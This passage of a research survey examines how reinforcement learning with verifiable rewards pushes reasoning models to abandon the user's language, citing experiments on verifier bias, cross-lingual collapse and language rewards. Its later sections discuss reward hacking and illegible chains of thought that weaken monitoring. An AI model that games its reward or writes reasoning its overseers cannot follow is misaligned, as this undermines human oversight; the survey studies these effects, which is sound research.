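Some of the changed verdicts probably reflect the judges' ordinary instability. Swapping the order of the two English responses changed 12.1% of verdicts on average, and Yin did not test how many would change if the English were reworded. But if the judges were equally unstable in every language, they would not be consistently less accurate outside English. They were also more sensitive to order in code-switched text, where swaps changed 18.1% of verdicts, compared with 14.9% in Chinese.

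Zhou, Luo and colleagues' design can show whether language outweighs correctness. Their judges had to choose, so even a slight preference could decide close cases. Yin's comparison of translations can show whether a judge rewards a language when the content is equal, but a slight preference may still produce a tie. GPT-4.1 Mini also produced the Chinese versions, so a preference for translated or model-written text could have helped them.

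The studies also used different judges, and Yin tested only one language besides English. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues controlled for perplexity in their regressions, language explained much less for Chinese than for Yoruba. Both results could therefore be right, since some judges may favor English over low-resource languages while others don't favor either English or Chinese.

If verdicts change with no consistent direction, the reward is noisier but favors no language, whereas the policy could exploit a steady preference for English during training. Yin found clear evidence of changed verdicts but not of a preference for English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues did find this preference in some judges, even when the question was in another language.

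### Answer checkers

Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, tested whether a verifier treats English, Japanese and Chinese equally on school mathematics problems. Three models each wrote eight solutions per problem for 80 problems in each language. The verifier accepted a final answer only if it matched the reference character for character. A second checker, which recognized the same number in different formats, determined which answers were correct.

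For each language l, they calculated the false-negative rate:

FNR(l) = probability that the verifier rejects an answer, given that the answer is correct

They define verifier language bias as the difference between the languages with the highest and lowest rates:

VLB = max FNR(l) − min FNR(l)

They also apply this definition to other error rates. A verifier that wrongly rejects half of the correct answers in every language is inaccurate but has zero bias.

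For Qwen3-8B, the verifier rejected 64.2% of correct answers in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. The bias was 0.569, the gap between the Japanese and Chinese rates. The Japanese rate was high because of a trivial formatting difference. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number, as in <18>.

The language with the most rejections differed between models. The average reward in the table is the share of all answers that were correct and accepted, because the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

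| Model | Language | Correct answers | Correct answers rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | English | 94.8% | 12.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Japanese | 75.0% | 64.2% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 81.3% | 7.3% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 93.3% | 34.5% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | Japanese | 70.8% | 14.3% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | Chinese | 81.9% | 11.1% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 81.7% | 34.2% | 0.54 |
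| Llama-3.1-8B | Japanese | 46.9% | 9.0% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 53.9% | 8.4% | 0.49 |

Qwen3-8B receives 0.56 more reward in English than in Japanese. About 0.20 of this gap reflects a difference in capability, and the verifier's scoring creates the rest. For Qwen3-4B, the verifier's scoring puts English at a disadvantage. The model is most accurate in English but receives the most reward in Chinese, because it often puts formatting marks around its English answers. The verifier also penalizes English most for Llama, but not enough to cancel the model's higher accuracy in English.

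Testing a verifier on a fixed list of answer formats would not have revealed this bias. When Zhou, Jiang and Zhou applied the same variations to the answers in all three languages, exact matching made errors on about 71% of them in each language. The bias appeared only with real model outputs, because each model formatted its answers differently in different languages.

The bias was also easy to remove. Asking Qwen3-8B for a plain number reduced it to 0.018 on a separate set of 20 problems. Training the model to follow that format reduced it to zero, although accuracy was still 15 points higher in English than in Japanese. This suggests that a policy could avoid the penalty by learning to drop the brackets rather than abandoning Japanese, since Japanese answers without brackets would receive higher rewards than the others in their group.

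Zhou, Jiang and Zhou then trained a model with GRPO using the exact-match reward. On 17 problems with four attempts at each, its accuracy rose from 64.7% (44 of 68 answers) to 73.5% (50 of 68). The verifier language bias, here calculated from the overall error rate, rose from 0.417 to 0.500. A model can therefore become more accurate without the bias going away, but the sample is too small to establish that training made the bias worse. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 75.0% to 87.5%, so there was no sign that the reward was suppressing correct Japanese reasoning. The researchers did not measure whether the model changed the language it wrote in, so the experiment is not evidence for or against drift.

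### How a small gap can grow

Even a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a policy uses a language. For the training objective with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In other words, the optimum multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Take the earlier example of a reference model that answers Ukrainian prompts in English 10% of the time, and suppose that every English response earns exactly 0.2 more than every Ukrainian one. If s is the original share of English and Δ is the difference in reward, then

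new share of English = s · exp(Δ/β) / [s · exp(Δ/β) + 1 − s]

With β at 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their GRPO runs, exp(0.2/0.05) is about 54.6. The new share of English responses is therefore 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 86%. A reward difference of 0.1 would raise the share to 45%. If English responses instead earned 0.2 less, perhaps because a reward model penalized answers in the wrong language, their share would fall to about 0.2%.

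This calculation assumes that the reward is constant within each language, which is reasonable for a fixed English bonus but not for a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 60% of the English responses to a prompt are correct and 40% of the Ukrainian ones are. The average rewards again differ by 0.2, but the optimal policy almost eliminates wrong answers in both languages. Correct English responses originally had probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and correct Ukrainian ones 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. English therefore ends up with only about 14% of the probability, which is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36).

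In practice, the share could be much higher than 14%. The optimum assumes that the policy can learn to produce only the correct responses in each language. Starting a response in English may be much easier to learn than fixing the mistakes in Ukrainian reasoning.

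## Why does a reward for correct answers pull reasoning into the dominant language?

Even a verifier that treats every language alike can pull a policy towards English if the policy solves more problems when it reasons in English.

### Early reports

Two early reports of reasoning models mixing languages date from January 2025. The first was that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. This model learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. The developers did not constrain the reasoning itself, because they wanted to see how it would develop without guidance. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

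*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the language mixing may have happened because the base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The finished R1 model may also reason in English about a question in another language, which the paper tentatively attributes to the base model getting better results in its two main languages. But mixed-language reasoning alone doesn't show that the reward caused the mixing, since a base model trained on two languages might already mix them before reinforcement learning.

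The second report concerned OpenAI's o1. According to TechSpot, users who had written only in English saw the model start reasoning in English, switch to Chinese, Persian or another language, and then answer in English. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the training data might be the cause. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind pointed to Chinese firms that supply expert-written reasoning data. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the switches to the habits of bilingual people and said he prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is one syllable.

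Gizmodo asked OpenAI for an explanation and did not immediately get one. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said outsiders could not confirm any of these theories because OpenAI discloses so little about how it builds its models. Because the cause remains unconfirmed, the o1 reports are weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

### Eight responses to a Ukrainian problem

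English can gain even when some of the Ukrainian responses are correct. Suppose a policy samples eight responses to a problem in Ukrainian, and a perfect verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Responses | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in Ukrainian, correct | 1 | +1 |
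| 4 in Ukrainian, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 2 in English, correct | 1 | +1 |

The average advantage is +1 for the English responses and (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3 for the Ukrainian ones. A correct response gets the same credit in either language, but four of the six responses that begin in Ukrainian fail, so the update makes the next response less likely to begin in Ukrainian.

More generally, let s be the share of English responses in the group, p_E and p_U the accuracy of the English and Ukrainian responses, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

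average advantage of English = (1 − s)(p_E − p_U) / σ

average advantage of Ukrainian = −s(p_E − p_U) / σ

The reward pushes the policy towards whichever language has the higher accuracy. If Ukrainian responses were correct more often, the same reward would push the policy towards Ukrainian.

The strength of the push also depends on how often the policy already uses each language. The expected change in the policy's preference for opening in English is proportional to

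s(1 − s)(p_E − p_U) / σ

Other things being equal, the pull toward English is about 25 times stronger when half the responses are in English than when 1% are, so drift can be slow at first and then very fast. When 1% of responses are in English, only about 8% of groups of eight contain even one.

Harder problems can strengthen the push toward English. Suppose all six Ukrainian responses are wrong and one of the two English responses is right. The accuracy gap is 50 points, smaller than the 67 points in the first example. But because correct responses are rare, the standard deviation is only 0.33. Dividing the gap by it gives a difference of 1.51 between the two languages' average advantages, up from 1.33 in the first example.

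### Cross-lingual collapse

Park, Kim and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025). They used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and trained small models on one language at a time with GRPO. A later version of the paper, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, covers five languages and adds OLMo 2 models.

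To keep the translated problems comparable, they retranslated sentences that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure, and in the later version they also checked that every number in the English problem appeared unchanged in the translation. They measured accuracy with a library that recognizes different ways of writing the same mathematical expression, so the results are less likely to be explained by a trivial formatting difference, like the brackets that caused so many of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers to be marked wrong.

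Llama-3.2-3B showed the clearest collapse when trained on Ukrainian problems. Its accuracy on the Ukrainian test rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from 97.9% to 0.3%. Most of the switch happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. The model answered one problem incorrectly in Ukrainian at step 100 and correctly in English at step 200.

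The table shows results on the translated GSM8K test before and after training. Where the two versions of the paper differ, the figures come from the later one. The English column gives each model's accuracy on the original English problems before training.

| Model | Training language | Accuracy in that language | English accuracy before | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 80.1% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
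| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 80.2% | 97.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Chinese | 62.1% → 63.4% | 73.9% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Korean | 38.7% → 42.2% | 73.9% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 73.8% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X 1.5B | Korean | 60.7% → 63.2% | 64.6% | 98.6% → 98.2% |
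| OLMo-2-1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 70.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 70.8% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Ukrainian | 7.4% → 45.2% | 70.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |

Larger models also varied. OLMo-2-7B switched almost entirely to English when trained on either Chinese or Korean, and its accuracy rose by 34 and 58 points, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 8 points in each language and still used that language for more than 90% of its words.

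If a collapsed model solves Chinese problems by reasoning in English, it should solve mostly the same problems in either language. Park and colleagues checked this by giving OLMo-2-7B each test problem in both English and Chinese. Before training, it solved 46.4% of problems in both versions and another 35.8% only in English. Training on Chinese problems changed these figures to 79.7% and 9.9%. Of the problems the trained model solved when they were written in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% when they were written in English. Park and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from using the model's existing English reasoning on Chinese prompts. The model's English accuracy also rose by about 7 points, so training did more than change which language the model reasoned in.

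The verifier doesn't check whether the English trace translates the problem correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a Japanese problem asks about roses and dahlias in a vase. The model's English response mistranslates the dahlias as daisies, but its total of 15 flowers is still correct.

### Which runs collapsed?

In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues say that collapse depends strongly on the model. In the first version, they had concluded that drift gets worse as a language's share of the pretraining data falls. Llama's results fit that pattern, with little change in Chinese, more in Korean and a collapse in Ukrainian. Other results don't fit it, since Qwen kept to Ukrainian and OLMo abandoned Chinese.

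A larger capability gap doesn't reliably predict collapse either. Before training, Llama did 33 points better on English problems than on Korean ones and 26 points better than on Ukrainian ones, yet it mostly kept to Korean and abandoned Ukrainian. Qwen had an even larger gap of 39 points in Ukrainian and did not drift on GSM8K. The gap may matter more at the extremes. HyperCLOVA X, which Naver trained with an emphasis on Korean, had a gap of only 4 points, while OLMo-2-1B, which abandoned all three languages, had a gap of at least 45 points.

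The mismatch may arise partly because these gaps compare accuracy on English and translated *prompts*, whereas GRPO compares English and Ukrainian *responses* to the same Ukrainian prompt. GRPO can reinforce English only if the policy sometimes samples it. Qwen may have stayed in Ukrainian because it almost never sampled anything else, but the word ratios don't show how often it produced a complete English response. If 2% of a model's words are English, perhaps 2% of its responses are entirely in English, and about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one. Or every response might contain a few English terms, with no complete English solution to reinforce.

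The results for HyperCLOVA X are also unclear. The text of the paper's first version reports that the model's share of Korean words fell by 8.3 points on MATH500, a test of harder problems, but the table shows a rise of 0.3 points.

Park and colleagues then tested whether harder training problems could make a previously stable run collapse. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had stayed in Korean when trained on GSM8K alone. The researchers added problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, a harder mathematics collection, and also tried supervised training, in which the model imitates Korean translations of worked solutions.

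| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words, GSM8K | MATH500 accuracy | Korean words, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSM8K only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, with harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, GSM8K only | 40.9% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 94.2% |
| Imitation, with harder problems | 42.5% | 96.8% | 30.9% | 94.5% |

The model's language did not change when it learned the harder problems by imitating Korean solutions. When it trained on them with GRPO, which lets the model find its own route to the answer, it switched to English and its MATH500 score rose much more.

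However, the GRPO runs also differed in length. According to the first version, the run on GSM8K alone lasted 1,000 steps and the run with harder problems lasted 2,000. After its first 1,000 steps, the harder run still used Korean for 89% of its words on GSM8K, only about five points less than the other run, so most of the collapse came later. Without a run of 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, the effect of harder problems can't be separated from that of longer training. Under the proposed mechanism, either could matter, since longer training gives a small initial preference for English more time to grow.

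### Making English less rewarding

If the models switch because English reasoning earns more reward, they should stop switching when it no longer does. Park and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Llama-3.2-3B and the Ukrainian problems. The first adds half the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for correctness:

r_total = r_correct + 0.5 × (share of words in Ukrainian)

The second gives a fixed bonus of 0.5 to any response that is at least half Ukrainian and more than ten words long. The length condition prevents the model from earning the bonus with a few words of Ukrainian. The third leaves the reward unchanged but discards any response that is at least half English and keeps sampling until the group is full.

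| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for mostly Ukrainian responses | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding mostly English responses | 63.8% | 88.0% |

All three methods largely prevented the collapse, but accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than without them. The models still scored 8 to 10 points higher than before training, so about half of the original improvement could be achieved without switching to English.

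The third method, discarding English responses, lowered accuracy almost as much as the language reward did. A language reward might lower accuracy just by adding a second training objective, but discarding responses adds no such objective. This supports the view that the original run gained part of its accuracy by reasoning in English.

In the example of eight responses, the language reward makes a correct Ukrainian response the best one, but it doesn't fully remove the incentive to use English. If each response uses only one language, a correct Ukrainian response earns 1.5, a correct English one 1 and a wrong Ukrainian one 0.5. A correct Ukrainian response now has an advantage of about +1.5. But the Ukrainian responses still average only 0.83, compared with 1 for the English ones, because so many are wrong. On such a problem, the policy would still be pushed slightly towards English until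 its Ukrainian improved. To prevent this, the language reward must be larger than the difference in accuracy, which is 0.67 here.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites another case in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped using the requested language altogether. Adding a language term to the reward fixed this without lowering accuracy.

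### Can a collapsed model recover?

The abstract of the first version of *Cross-lingual Collapse* calls the collapse "largely irreversible". To test whether further training could restore reasoning in the target language, Park and colleagues took a version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with GRPO on Korean GSM8K. The share of Korean words fell steeply.

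This shows that collapse can also happen in a model that already reasons at length, but it is weak evidence that collapse can't be undone. The model was still using some Korean when the extra training began, and the paper describes that training as a second round of GRPO, the same method that had caused collapse in other models. A better test would be to train a collapsed model on Korean solutions or with a reward for using Korean. The later version of the paper drops "irreversible" from the abstract and calls the phenomenon "difficult to reverse" in an appendix.

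A low share of Korean words also doesn't show that a model can no longer reason in Korean, since it may just default to another language. An experiment from July 2026 illustrates the difference.

### Drift towards Chinese

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied models that behave like a mixture of simpler policies. They suggest that reinforcement learning may mainly change how often a model follows each policy and leave the policies mostly intact.

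In their mathematical version, the model follows policy i with probability w_i, which depends on an adjustable score η_i. If r_i is the policy's average reward and R̄ is the average over the whole mixture, training changes the score at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

They prove that the probability of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually goes to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward while others do worse, the tied policy that starts out most common pulls further ahead of the other tied policies. Applied to language, this means a language could take over because it earns more reward or, among equally successful languages, because the model already uses it more. The dominant language often has both advantages. The theory assumes the component policies never change, so it leaves out the possibility that the model gets better at reasoning in Ukrainian.

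For their language experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues gave a Gemma model easy multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The underlying questions were of the same kind, so only the label distinguished the two sets. They first trained the model by imitation to follow a mixture of two policies:

- Reason in English, answer correctly on A and refuse to answer on B.
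- Reason in Chinese, answer correctly on B and refuse to answer on A.

The original model produced the Chinese examples by translating its own English reasoning. The imitation stage worked largely as intended. When the trained model reasoned in Chinese, for example, it answered 88% of B questions correctly and refused 98% of A questions. When it could choose the language, it reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time.

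They then trained the model with GRPO only on B questions. The reward depended on the final answer, not on the language of the reasoning. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Chinese reasoning, A | Chinese reasoning, B | Correct, A | Correct, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 40% | 42% | 55% | 38% |
| After GRPO on B | 95% | 97% | 11% | 87% |

The reward moved the model away from English because reasoning in Chinese led to correct answers on the training questions. The direction of drift depended on which language had the advantage under the reward, and Barzdukas and colleagues had built in an advantage for Chinese. The dominant language usually has that advantage in ordinary models, but a model that did better in Chinese on some kind of problem could drift towards Chinese for the same reason. This makes it more plausible that training caused o1's Chinese reasoning, though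 it doesn't show that it did.

The run's KL penalty did little to prevent the switch. With β at 0.04, moving from 42% to 97% Chinese incurs a penalty of only about 0.03 if nothing else changes, while accuracy on B rose by 0.49.

The switch to Chinese also carried over to the A questions. The model had learned to refuse those questions when it reasoned in Chinese, so its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%. It probably had not lost its science knowledge, since it was answering similar questions correctly under the other label. Training on one kind of problem could therefore change the language a model uses on another kind, even if the change doesn't help there.

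Barzdukas and colleagues created this conflict deliberately, and they caution that their models may not closely resemble natural failures. Ordinary models don't usually refuse a whole category of questions in one language, and few start with such an even split between two languages. The experiment shows that a correctness reward can cause this kind of drift, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

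## Is reasoning in another language hacking, or a better way to solve the problem?

If a policy solves more problems written in Ukrainian by reasoning in English, an accurate verifier is rewarding a real improvement, but the user may not be able to read the reasoning. Several experiments measure how much switching languages helps, mostly by making a model keep to one language and counting the extra mistakes.

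### Blocking the other language

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model that mixes languages unusually often. When they gave it the MATH500 problems in Chinese, 77.4% of its responses included some English, although English made up only about 4% of the tokens. Most switches were short, such as "undefined" or "Cauchy" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Sometimes the model got stuck and continued entirely in English, but often still failed to solve the problem.

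Li, Xin and colleagues tested whether using English helped the model by blocking every English token at each step of writing. They still allowed mathematical notation, so the model had to continue in Chinese. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.0017). The same model answered the same problems both ways, so blocking English must have caused the drop. But as they acknowledge, ruling out a model's preferred word can disrupt it in any language, so the result doesn't show that reasoning in English is better.

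The same test had the opposite result on 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, where the model was more accurate with English blocked. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems, which appear mostly in Chinese in its pretraining data, but switches to English anyway.

They also tested individual switches on the exam problems by blocking a switch the model was about to make, or forcing one where both languages were likely, and comparing the final answers. Of 2,670 switches, 382 led to a correct answer where the model would otherwise have been wrong, 268 did the reverse, and 2,020 made no difference. The paper calls language mixing "a strategic reasoning behavior", but from these counts it looks more like a habit that helps slightly more often than it hurts. A small network trained to predict which switches would help raised accuracy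 by 2.9 points on the exam and 1.6 on MATH500.

A separate training run gives some evidence that GRPO reinforces mixing because mixed responses score higher. Li, Xin and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on English problems at several points in training. The share of responses that mixed English and Chinese rose from 25% to 100%. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, for example 0.66 against 0.41 at step 600. At step 1,200 single-language responses scored higher, yet mixing kept rising. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per test. If that was the sample size, the reversal depends on nine single-language responses.

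### Mixing languages or choosing the stronger one

The benefit could come from combining two languages or from using the one the model reasons in best. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange et al., 2025) compared these possibilities by restricting which scripts a model could use in its trace. The study used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth to test three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

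Restricting the traces for Hindi puzzles to Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. Restricting them to Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, gave the lowest accuracy. Arabic and Japanese showed the same pattern. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the usual script worked about as well as no restriction, and forcing a different one lowered accuracy.

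Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them. In these models, the advantage seems to come from using a stronger language rather than from mixing languages. Restricting the script is only a rough way to restrict the language, since Latin script also permits French and romanized Hindi.

The models also did better on Hindi puzzles when restricted to Latin script than when free to choose, so switching more often would have helped them. Further training on correctness alone could therefore push them more towards English.

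### Training on Chinese and German problems

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on math problems in one language at a time, then tested it on MATH500 problems in six languages. After training on Chinese or German problems, the model never responded in the training language.

They then added an instruction to use the language of the question and changed the reward to

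r = 0.5 × r_correct + 0.5 × r_language

As a comparison, they trained other versions with an instruction and reward for using a different language from the question.

| Training problems | Language reward | Average accuracy | Chinese problems answered in Chinese | German problems answered in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 55.7% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Chinese | None | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
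| Chinese | For the question's language | 53.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Chinese | For a different language | 58.5% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| German | None | 61.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| German | For the question's language | 52.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| German | For a different language | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rewarding the use of the question's language lowered average accuracy by 7.4 points after Chinese training and 9.4 after German training. But rewarding the use of a different language also lowered it, by 2.8 and 1.4 points, even though the models were already switching. Some of the loss in the first case therefore probably comes from adding an instruction and a second reward. Subtracting the smaller losses from the larger ones leaves 4.6 and 8.0 points as a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by keeping to the question's language.

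The design of the reward may have made that drop in accuracy larger. If matching the language counts as much as being correct, a wrong answer in German gets at least as much reward as a correct one in English.

The version trained on English problems helps show where the gain came from. It scored 62.7% on English problems, and the German-trained version scored 62.8%. On German problems, the English-trained version nearly always responded in German and scored 50.9%, while the German-trained version never responded in German and scored 60.7%. German training thus brought accuracy on German problems close to the English level without raising the English level, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned to use its existing English reasoning on German questions. Huang and colleagues also suggest that German's grammatical complexity could encourage more flexible reasoning, but the simpler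 explanation accounts for these scores.

### Rewarding English or the user's language

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, made a much broader comparison, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. They trained the models on automatically generated mathematics and logic tasks and rewarded them for reasoning either in English or in the language of the problem. A response earned the language reward only if its answer was correct:

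reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × language)

Here each term is 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer in the right language earns nothing.

Rewarding English reasoning gave better results on average. On the languages used in training, the advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. It was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Dobler and colleagues conclude that English can partly make up for weak reasoning in the user's language, but that the loss from avoiding English may be acceptable where readable reasoning matters.

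These averages leave out some of the hardest cases. GRPO can reinforce only what a model already samples, so the study rewarded the problem's language only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces used it. For SmolLM3-3B and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language besides English to qualify.

Individual models also varied widely. Gemma-3-4B trained on Bengali problems became much worse at easy mathematics when rewarded for reasoning in Bengali, and much better when rewarded for reasoning in English. It showed no such loss with Swahili. The English reward could also reduce accuracy. With it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on hard mathematics problems in its training language fell by an average of 15.7 points. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

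### What the user loses

A Ukrainian speaker who can't read English can't use an English trace to find a mistake, even if the final answer is in Ukrainian. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that reasoning models usually answered in the language of the question but mixed languages in the trace. They attribute this to training, which generally supervises the answer and leaves the reasoning steps unconstrained.

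They also found more mixing on harder problems, where the user may have the most reason to check the working. They measured it by the entropy of the languages in a trace:

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l

where p_l is the share of lines in language l. A trace that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03. For the largest of the distilled models, average entropy rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.39 in college mathematics. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Entropy misses complete switches, however, because a trace entirely in English scores zero even if the question was in Hindi.

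A model's accuracy on Ukrainian problems may also rise because it understands the questions better, even if it hasn't become better at reasoning in Ukrainian. In the experiments by Dobler and colleagues, training on Swahili tasks with a reward for English reasoning raised accuracy on Swahili tasks by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 points for training on Telugu tasks, the next best choice. The models reasoned mostly in English either way, so the extra 11.7 points probably reflect better comprehension of the Swahili tasks and don't show that the models could explain their solutions in Swahili.

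Training can improve reasoning in the target language if the reward favors that language. With a reward for using the question's language, the average score of Huang and colleagues' German-trained model rose from 30.9% before training to 52.0%. The unrestricted model gained more, but its users could no longer follow its reasoning in their own language.

Even a trace in the user's language may be hard to check. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a separate verifier could recover a model's answer from its trace. Recovering the answer became harder on 17 tasks after reinforcement learning for correct answers. On matrix problems, for example, the model could learn shortcuts that raised accuracy, while its traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate results. A user reading such a trace in Ukrainian would have little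 to verify.

### Foreign words and unreadable text

Many people can read an English or Chinese trace, and others can translate it. Text that nobody can follow is a more serious problem for monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to score legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models did well on both measures when solving difficult problems.

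The same model can produce both readable foreign words and degraded text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the discussion under the blog post *The unintelligibility is ours*, reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tested the model, found that the foreign words often made sense within the English sentences. They were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

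Evidence that unreadable text helps a model is weak. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a researcher who writes as Jozdien reported that DeepSeek-R1 often produced illegible reasoning on difficult science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or trace), the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with the model hosted by a different company. Each test collected three responses to each of 100 questions, and GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility.

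| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original test) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions with the least legible traces in the original test, 78% of answers were wrong in that test, compared with 48% in the repeat. Much of the gibberish therefore probably came from how Targon ran the model, not from anything R1 learned in training.

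Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper had not supported some of its claims, but added that illegible text might still help a model more than no text, even if legible reasoning would help more. Nostalgebraist had not tested that. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, describes further difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using LLM judges to detect it.

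OpenAI's o3 produced stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter who had studied o3's traces attributes most of the repetition to safety training at a later stage, and says that reinforcement learning for capabilities had already changed what some words meant. Nostalgebraist replies that many other models, some of them more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English. If so, strong reasoning doesn't require strange text. The commenter objects that those models' developers may have trained the traces to be legible, which outsiders usually can't check.

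A trace can also be hard to use even if it contains no gibberish, because a capable model might leave out steps that a weaker one needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that strong models need to write traces that weaker ones can follow, partly because developers may come to rely on weaker models as monitors.

### Applying the two definitions

Under the strict definition, the German-trained model of Huang and colleagues was not reward hacking. Switching languages raised its reward because it was more capable in the other language, and would have done so even with an error-free verifier.

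Under the broad definition, switching languages is hacking if the designers value readable German reasoning more than the accuracy that switching adds. A rough estimate of that gain is 9.8 points, the difference on German problems between the English-trained and German-trained models. If the gain is 1.3 to 4.1 points, as in the averages of Dobler and colleagues, a weaker preference for German would be enough. The designers of a tutoring program that has to show students how to solve a problem might easily have such a preference, while the designers of a program that returns only a number, with nobody reading the trace, might not.

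DeepSeek's developers seem to have applied different standards to R1-Zero and R1. They deliberately left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained, so its language mixing did not violate any requirement they had set. For R1, they added a reward for consistent language and accepted a small loss of accuracy. If they had forgotten that reward and R1 had mixed languages as a result, the mixing could have counted as hacking under the broad definition.

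Unreadable text is a separate case. It can be hacking in the broad sense if it helps the model find correct answers but prevents monitoring that the designers wanted. If it doesn't increase the reward and persists only because nothing discourages it, it is harmful drift but not hacking under either definition.

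## Does the drift reach the answer the user reads?

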